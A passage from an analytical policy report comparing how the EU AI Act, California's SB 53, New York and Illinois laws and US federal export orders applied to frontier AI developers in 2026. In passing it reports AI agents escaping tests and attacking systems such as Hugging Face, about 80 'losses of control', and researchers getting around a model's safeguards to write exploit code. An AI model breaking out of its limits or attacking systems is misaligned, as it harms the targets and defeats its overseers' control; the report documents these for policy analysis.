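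The public also can't tell how much SB 53's confidential incident reports have contributed, because the state's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. In the complaint, the state attributes the figure of 80 losses of control to OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's office, not to an SB 53 report.

### New York before 2027

New York couldn't use the RAISE Act against OpenAI in 2026. But if OpenAI had misled New Yorkers about its safeguards, the state's Attorney General could still have sued under its general consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive business practices.

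A state can sue a leading developer over safety without a frontier AI law, as Florida did in June 2026. Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under a state law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Uthmeier alleges that they rushed ChatGPT to market, ignored expert warnings and falsely assured users that it was safe. The case concerns harm to users, such as self-harm and addiction, so it doesn't establish that the same law would cover an attack by an escaped agent.

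### The two responses compared

| Date in 2026 | Authority and action | Legal basis | Result by 6 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | Commission sends security questions to some advanced developers | AI Act | No published findings |
| August | Commission sends copyright questions to more than 30 companies | AI Act | No published findings |
| By 6 September | California opens a formal investigation of OpenAI | State law | Subpoena and lawsuit |
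| End of September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | Attorney General's investigative powers | State calls the response inadequate |
| By 12 October | Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents | AI Act | Both have replied; Commission is assessing the replies |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | No ruling |
| December or January, according to Bloomberg | Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Act | Not announced |

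California went further than the European Commission in less time, but only against OpenAI. The Commission has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it may open cases against both.

Supporters of the state laws can fairly claim that an American authority, rather than the Commission, was first to take a frontier developer to court over the attacks. It is harder to credit SB 53 for this, because California could have brought both of its stated claims without it, and Florida had sued OpenAI five months earlier without such a law. The Commission's requests, by contrast, depended on powers that the AI Act had given it only weeks before the first request.

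## How American developers responded

Five large American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta refused. OpenAI and Anthropic came to support California's and Illinois's laws, although OpenAI first proposed that signing the Code should count as complying with California's law. Both have since published new safety frameworks. Anthropic's follows California law, while OpenAI's also borrows from the Code.

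### The companies that signed

OpenAI was the first American company to sign the EU Code of Practice, according to its *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). It had announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign if the AI Board approved the text. OpenAI noted that EU countries are among its top markets for subscribers, software developers and business customers, which fits the argument that Europe is too valuable to leave. Most of the announcement was about data centres, schools and startups. OpenAI complained that in Europe "the limelight has been taken by regulation" and asked the EU to keep compliance simple for small companies.

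Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. It also asked for flexibility, because the industry is still working out how to assess some of the risks the Code lists. It wanted groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to help set common standards.

Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final text was better than the first draft but could still slow AI development in Europe. It was worried about departures from existing EU copyright law, steps that delay approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

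Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign once it had read the documents, according to an article on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. Smith welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Microsoft and Amazon both signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both presented the Code as close to what they already did. OpenAI listed its Preparedness Framework, system cards and network of outside testers. Anthropic said the frameworks the Code requires would build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy it first published in 2023. If they are right, signing required little change, so their signatures are weak evidence that the EU changed their behaviour. But a company has reason to exaggerate how much it was already doing, since admitting that a law forced it to improve would draw attention to earlier gaps.

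The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by September. Eight names were gone and one was new, but none of the large American developers had left. The Commission says signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Signatories can use it to argue about what the Code means, which may become valuable now that the Commission can impose fines.

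### xAI and Meta

xAI objected to the Code's copyright rules, not its safety rules. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said that it "supports AI safety". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach and said other parts of the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". xAI therefore accepted the chapter with the most demanding commitments and rejected the two that apply to every developer. Google's complaint about copyright was similar, but Google signed anyway.

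Meta rejected the whole Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that want to build on them. His statement didn't identify which measures went beyond the Act, so it is hard to test.

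In July 2026 Meta signed an EU code on labelling AI-generated content, after refusing in 2025 to sign a different code that would have required outside evaluation and reports on its models. PPC Land (2026) points out that the labelling code supports Article 50 of the AI Act, which concerns what models produce, and doesn't commit Meta to anything on systemic risk. The code also resembled Meta's existing practice. Meta said it had been working on such labels since February 2024, but warned that too many of them could end up "overwhelming people".

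### Company positions on the state laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California passed it. The company preferred a federal law but said that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked the bill's reliance on disclosure and contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed. Anthropic also argued that, without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes and publish less.

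Anthropic wanted California to go further by requiring developers to give more detail about their tests, letting regulators update the rules, and recognising that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's own 2026 Claude models fell below that threshold.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request came a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These rules would address a gap, because SB 53 lets developers decide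 how closely to watch a model during tests.

Expanded rules might also help OpenAI against its competitors. The company said that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expanded rules could create a "moat" around established developers by raising costs for newer ones, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. The moat argument is weaker while SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which can afford to monitor their tests. It would be stronger if California extended the rules to smaller developers.

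OpenAI and Anthropic initially backed different Illinois bills in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI supported one on catastrophic harm, while Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315, which the Illinois House passed 110 to 0, according to The X Radio. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez as saying that the law would set a baseline for "every leading AI developer". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the approach shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a national standard, an idea it calls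 "reverse federalism".

Google, xAI and Meta didn't immediately reply when reporters asked about SB 315, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Trade groups opposed the bill. WIRED reports that one of them, the Chamber of Progress, lists Google and Amazon among its partners, though partners don't necessarily share all of its positions.

*Show Your Work*, a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says industry groups called an audit requirement premature because nobody had certified any auditors or agreed on a method. The centre considers this argument weak. It also reports that industry heavily influenced the negotiations that removed audits from New York's RAISE Act. Companies that say little in public about a state law may still have helped shape it.

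### OpenAI's proposal to California

On 11 August 2025, nine days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom. California had not yet passed SB 53. The letter, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked the state to treat a frontier developer as complying with its requirements if the developer did either of two things:

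- sign a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice;
- enter a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice and had committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models for national security risks.

Lehane's best argument was that some tests require classified information or national security specialists, which a state doesn't have, so California would do better to encourage developers to work with agencies that do. Lehane also did not want companies to have to follow overlapping sets of rules, and warned that Chinese developers would gain if American ones had to.

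The proposal would have removed most of what SB 53 added. For example, California couldn't have fined Kestrel's developer for skipping the biology test it had promised. The company would already have complied with SB 53 by signing the Code, so only the EU could have acted on the missing test.

Under that wording, a company would also have benefited from signing the Code, even if it didn't follow it. The Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026, so for the first seven months of that year a signatory could have ignored its commitments without risking a penalty in the EU or California. The federal option was even looser, because the letter set no minimum requirements for an agreement. Californians would also have lost the right to read a large developer's framework, since the Code doesn't require developers to publish one in full.

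In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critic writing as nomadsvagabonds called the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI wanted to choose the regulator that suited it best. That fairly describes how the proposal would have worked, but the Code's rules on evaluation are stricter than California's, so OpenAI wasn't simply asking for easier rules. California would, however, have given up its ability to enforce the rules.

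PYMNTS described the letter as a change of strategy. OpenAI had long wanted a single federal framework that would override state rules, but it turned to the states after an attempt in Congress to suspend their AI laws failed. PYMNTS also reported that OpenAI had lobbied the Commission to weaken the Code it was now recommending to California.

None of the three states accepted the idea, though SB 53 has a narrow version of it for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows the designated document also meets the state's reporting duty. This exception doesn't cover EU rules or the duty to publish and follow a framework. A developer can mention the Code in its California framework, because the law requires the framework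 to describe how the developer uses international standards, but it must then follow the framework.

### Safety frameworks before and after the laws

If European law were changing how American developers behave at home, the change should be visible in their safety policies. Any such change is hard to identify because OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety policies years before any law required them.

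| Date | Document | Connection to the laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary |
| April 2025 | Update to the Preparedness Framework | Voluntary |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Written for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Written for both SB 53 and the EU |

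Anthropic published its new framework less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect and more than four months after the EU's duties began. The company was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the California law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic discussed SB 53 at length but didn't mention the EU.

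The risks Anthropic listed also suggest that it was responding to California's SB 53. They were cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage or loss of control by the AI. The Code's fourth compulsory risk, harmful manipulation, appears in neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's list. Anthropic may still assess manipulation in the framework it gives the AI Office in confidence, so the published document is good evidence that SB 53 had an effect but does little to show that the Code had none.

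Anthropic described much of the framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years", but said the law now prevents developers from quietly abandoning such commitments as models improve or competition increases.

But Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which can go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI also has its Preparedness Framework alongside its newer framework. A company can therefore put its more ambitious promises in a document that a regulator may find harder to enforce. In California, however, a developer that misleads the public about how it manages catastrophic risk can still face a penalty, whichever document contains the statement.

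OpenAI's policies provide better evidence of European influence. The 2023 Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of its main risk categories, but OpenAI dropped it in the April 2025 update, when it was free to do so. After signing the Code, OpenAI committed in its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework to assessing all four of the Code's compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation, which is similar to persuasion. None of the three state laws requires that, so the change is hard to explain without the EU.

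It is less clear whether OpenAI's testing changed. Its later system cards left out the framework's risk tiers, an omission the Midas Project complained about. The public can therefore see that OpenAI added a European category to a policy that California can enforce, but not whether anyone used it.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, a few weeks after the EU's duties began. The timing fits a Brussels effect, but Google had been researching manipulation for years and might have added the topic anyway.

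These policies apply to a company's models, not just the versions it sells in Europe. Anthropic's covers its frontier models generally, and OpenAI promised to assess each new model. American customers therefore benefit from any test that the EU prompted. There is little evidence of a worldwide effect beyond this. The effect is clearest in one category of risk, and the companies had already adopted most of the rest of their policies before either law applied to them.

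### Slow answers to the AI Office

Unlike the three frontier laws, the AI Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content. If the Act was binding in practice before the Commission could impose fines, large developers should have been publishing these summaries by early 2026.

American developers were reluctant, according to an AI Office official quoted in March in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including through the mandatory summary. The official wanted companies to do more without waiting for the enforcement powers to take effect.

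Part of this hesitation may have been lawful, because models on the EU market before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027. Google had also said publicly that it feared for its trade secrets, and a description of training data can reveal a lot about how a developer built its model. Still, the "technical compliance dialogues" sound less productive in the official's account than in the Commission's. That account also helps explain why the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training summaries within weeks of gaining the power to punish false or incomplete answers.

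Most of the largest developers have signed the Code, which commits them to a set of practices, so the companies that hesitated to show the regulator their data probably included some signatories.

### European access to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos was the most prominent model that European authorities struggled to get in 2026. Anthropic gave a reason other than the AI Act for the delay, and the United States government later added a second reason.

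Anthropic limited the April preview to roughly 200 organisations. It cited the potential for misuse, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The limit wasn't aimed at Europe in particular, since most American companies couldn't use the preview either.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen to ask for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Parliament also invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, then said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", as quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

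By the end of May, Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA join the testing programme for its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains that the two sides still had to settle how the EU would keep the model secure. The US export order of June then barred foreign nationals from using the model. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the order cut ENISA off, while some early American testers, including the security firm Dragos, kept access to the preview.

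ENISA was finally testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency still didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it on 3 September, whereas Anthropic took five months to provide access to its model. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the agency had already received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both companies were subject to the same AI Act, so the Act can't explain the difference. Anthropic's caution, the negotiations over security and the export order explain it better.

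Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to test models. The Next Web mistakenly credits Article 55 with letting regulators examine models, and presents ENISA's tests as an early example of the Act at work. Nobody has reported that the Commission used its power here. The power may have encouraged Anthropic to finish the negotiations, since Pisonero Hernández quotes Virkkunen as telling Parliament in June that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August. But Anthropic had offered access two months before that, and the Commission hasn't said whether the pressure made a difference.

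## Federal action at home and pressure on Europe

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order cut ENISA off from Mythos and led Anthropic to take two models offline for 18 days. Congress had passed no AI safety law that authorised this, and the department relied on its power over exports. By early December, neither the Commission nor any state had affected a frontier model as much.

### The order on Mythos and Fable

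On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce sends these private letters fairly often, usually to tell a company that it needs a licence to ship chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

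This letter was far broader, requiring a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, but not permanent residents, whom export law doesn't count as foreign persons. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cites a copy of the letter that Bloomberg saw. Under the Export Control Reform Act, an individual who wilfully breaks such an order can go to prison for up to 20 years. The AI Act and the three state laws contain no comparable penalty. The order was binding, provided Commerce had the authority to issue it.

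Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick cited two powers in his letter. One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. This is the risk Lutnick named, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

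Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend that far. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't have it. The rule also concerns military intelligence in particular countries, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off a law firm in Canada.

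No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to set the order aside but dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the Act requires for emerging technologies, and whether other models sold to the public had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

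The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if the results are right, the order removed very little danger.

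On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, and on 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to require a licence again "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Spencer Fane.

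Those commitments aren't clearly binding duties, because neither side has published the detailed terms and there is no known penalty for breaking them. But Commerce could respond to a breach by trying to take the models off the market again, which would cost Anthropic far more than California's $1 million penalty.

### Voluntary reviews

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a much softer approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order places no binding duty on developers and states that it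 doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of what they can do in cyberattacks. This test could cover an efficient model that falls below the states' compute threshold. But a developer can't work out the result from its own records, as it can for the compute threshold.

The White House said in August that the framework was complete but wouldn't disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Fortune (2026) cites a report that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the government's review. If so, participating developers accept a restriction on internal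 use that neither the AI Act nor SB 53 expressly imposes.

Testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation are also voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed them in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements.

Officials also made requests outside any published procedure. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but started with a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, cites two unnamed people who said officials had begun deciding which organisations get early access. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*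 (Stan, 2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

A company could lawfully have refused any of these requests. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies could not realistically refuse after the June order. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its argument. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the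 company had been planning open access.

OpenAI said what it would otherwise have done, then did something else because a government asked, although it had no binding duty to do so. That is better evidence of a rule binding in practice than anything available for SB 53 or the Code of Practice.

Anthropic and the think tank both accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but they want Congress to create that power, with a public standard and a way to challenge decisions. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. A developer can work out what would violate SB 53 by reading it, but has no comparable way to tell what would lead Commerce to send another letter.

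### The FTC and federal criminal law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among them. The order to answer is binding because the FTC can go to court to enforce it. The inquiry doesn't require the companies to make a model safer, and it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The FTC can also sue a company for deceiving consumers, much as California has done under its own law.

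Federal computer crime law binds everyone, including AI developers. In his June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. The main statute punishes intentional access, so prosecutors could use it against a criminal who directs an agent to break into a hospital's computers, but they would struggle to use it against a developer whose agent accidentally escaped from a test.

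### American complaints about European rules

The administration has objected to European digital regulation since its first weeks in office. Most of its threats concern the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can treat competitors and customers. Few of them concern the AI Act.

| Date | American action | European rules at issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
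| February 2025 | Vice-President JD Vance criticises "excessive regulation" at the Paris AI summit | AI rules in general, the Digital Services Act and data protection law |
| February 2025 | President Trump threatens tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations | Digital taxes and platform rules |
| April 2025 | The US mission to the EU urges the Commission not to adopt the draft Code of Practice | The AI Act |
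| August 2025 | A joint trade statement commits both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" | Digital trade in general, with no mention of the AI Act |
| August 2025 | Trump threatens new tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes and laws on digital services and markets |
| November 2025 | Lutnick links relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in EU digital rules | Mainly platform rules |
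| December 2025 | The US Trade Representative threatens fees and restrictions on European service companies | Taxes, fines and rules that affect American service companies |
| December 2025 | The State Department bars former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners from the country | The Digital Services Act and content moderation |

Only the April 2025 intervention directly targeted the rules for frontier developers, and it carried no announced penalty. The Commission published the Code three months later.

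The United States may have held back from stronger action against the AI Act because the Act hadn't yet cost any American company money. The last two threats in the table came within three weeks of the Commission's €120 million fine against X under the Digital Services Act. A fine against OpenAI or Google under the AI Act could be much larger and could provoke the same response.

### What the Omnibus changed

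The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and education had been due in August 2026 and now apply from December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

From 2 December 2027, some organisations must assess the effects of high-risk AI on fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until January 2027.

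The Omnibus did not change the chapter on general-purpose models or its August 2026 enforcement date, so frontier developers gained very little from the delay unless they also sell high-risk systems.

### Who wanted the delay

The timing gives some support to the view that Washington caused the delay. In July 2025 the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause in the AI Act. The trade statement and Trump's renewed tariff threat followed in August, and the Commission proposed the delay in November. The *Financial Times* reported that month that the Commission was considering changes under pressure from technology companies and the US government.

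But Europeans had been asking for a delay independently of Washington. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the rules on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In September, Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, proposed pausing the high-risk rules. In addition, European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to comply.

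The EU's choice of which rules to delay points more towards these European causes. It postponed the high-risk rules, and missing standards were a reason to do so. Delaying the chapter on general-purpose models would have been a more obvious way to satisfy Washington and the largest American developers, since that was the part the US mission had complained about. American pressure may have made the Commission readier to reopen the Act, but the evidence doesn't show that it determined the outcome.

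Pressure could have more effect on enforcement, because the Commission can delay a case without changing any law. In September 2025 its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly held up a competition fine against Google because of concern about American tariffs. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine less than a week later. A delay in opening an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would be much harder for outsiders to detect.

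### How durable the EU rules are

The text of the AI Act is durable enough to support the case for Brussels. To change it, the Commission must propose an amendment, and Parliament and the member states must agree. They could have used the Omnibus to delay the duties on frontier developers, but they left those duties unchanged soon after the American threats.

The Commission's willingness to use the Act is less certain. It hasn't yet fined anyone under the chapter on general-purpose models, so nobody knows whether it would keep a large fine in place if Trump responded with tariffs on European cars. Uuk cites reporting that Brussels hopes to make more progress on global AI rules now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. A Democratic Congress wouldn't remove the immediate pressure, because the executive branch controls visas and export licences and has wide powers over tariffs.

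The case for Brussels also depends on American companies being able to sell their best models in Europe. The June order showed that Washington can prevent this overnight. While a licence requirement is in force, the size of the European market gives a company little reason to defy it, and the Commission can't order Commerce to grant a licence.

Access for testing is just as exposed to federal pressure. Britain's institute tests models by agreement, so Anthropic broke no British law by withholding Mythos 5.1. Heron's developer, however, would have a binding duty to hand over the model's weights if the Commission formally demanded them under Article 92, and a White House request to withhold them wouldn't excuse a refusal. If Washington issued an export order blocking the transfer, the developer would almost certainly obey it, because defying the order would be a crime for which its executives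 could go to prison, while refusing the Commission would risk a fine of up to 3 percent of its turnover.

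## Whether preempting state laws would leave Brussels alone

If Congress overrode the three state laws and passed nothing in their place, the EU might become the only government with binding rules for the most capable American models.

1. Only the EU and the states place binding duties on American developers of frontier models.
2. Federal preemption would remove the states' duties.
3. Congress would put nothing binding in their place.
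4. The EU's duties would remain.
5. So Brussels would be the only binding regulator.

The fourth premise is the safest, because Congress can't repeal an EU law and the EU kept its duties for frontier developers when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. The second and third depend on which bill Congress passes, and the first is too broad as worded.

### Who makes the argument

Few people state the argument in full. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* comes close. It argues that the White House's March 2026 recommendations would stop "the only governments that are regulating AI" from doing so, while adding almost no federal rules. That covers the first three premises but leaves out Brussels, although the EU's duties had applied for more than seven months by then.

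Supporters of preemption mostly worry about US states rather than Brussels. President Trump complained in November 2025 of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that several Republicans wanted to stop a few large Democratic states, such as California and New York, from deciding the nation's AI policy.

If Americans shouldn't live under California's rules, they have even more reason to object to rules written in Brussels. But that objection supports a federal statute, not preemption alone. Removing SB 53 would leave the AI Act in force and take away rules that at least some Americans had voted for through their legislators. The shared history of the European and American texts also gives little support to the view that the states are copying Europe, which might lead someone to favor preemption as a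 way to stop them.

### Preemption with nothing in return

The 2025 moratorium fits the second and third premises best. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on states enforcing almost any law that regulates AI. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, writes that the ban would have virtually eliminated state law aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". California hadn't yet passed SB 53, and it would have had little reason to pass a law it couldn't enforce.

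As Congress debated the bill, supporters of the moratorium shortened it to five years and applied it only to states that accepted new federal broadband money. California could presumably have kept its powers by turning the money down. The Senate still removed the moratorium, by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again in November with a late addition to the annual defence bill, but that failed too. The AI provisions that Congress passed in that bill concern how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

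A bare moratorium might also have failed in court. As Fu and Phillips-Robins explain, the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't bar states from legislating in a field unless it also sets federal rules for the private parties involved. Those rules may not have to be strict, however. In 1978 Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while loosening the federal rules too.

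When Congress has overridden state laws, it has usually replaced them with federal rules, but those rules are sometimes much weaker. Less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect, Congress banned such state laws and substituted a far weaker federal standard. It could do something similar with AI. For example, a federal statute might require only that developers file a one-page safety statement every year. That requirement would be binding, so the third premise would be false, but the EU would still be the only authority imposing substantial duties.

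### The executive order and the Colorado case

An executive order directs federal agencies and can't itself repeal a state law. Trump's order of December 2025 therefore looked for indirect ways to weaken state AI laws. According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, it gave four agencies work to do:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
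- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and declare the states that have them ineligible for certain broadband funds.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain how far its power over deceptive practices overrides state law.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

Only the Justice Department met its deadline. By late June 2026 Commerce still hadn't published its list, and the FCC was waiting for it. The FCC's standard was the only part of the order that might have replaced state duties with federal ones. But the FCC regulates communications, and would have had to show that Congress had given it authority over AI models.

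The task force's first case concerned Colorado's AI Act, which required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions in areas such as jobs and housing. xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's Attorney General agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, a federal court blocked the law, and the state's legislators then replaced it with a narrower one.

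Jung counts this as a win for the task force, but it is weak evidence that a lawsuit would block SB 53. Colorado's governor had expressed reservations about the law he signed, and the state agreed to stop enforcing it before the court acted. California has shown no such reluctance. The Justice Department also relied on a private company to bring the case, and it would have fewer potential partners against SB 53 because Anthropic endorsed that law and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it. Each successful lawsuit would also remove only one law.

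Political pressure is quicker. The White House announced that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican-sponsored AI transparency bill in Utah, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*. Such pressure probably matters most in Republican-controlled states. New York enacted the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months later.

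### The March 2026 recommendations

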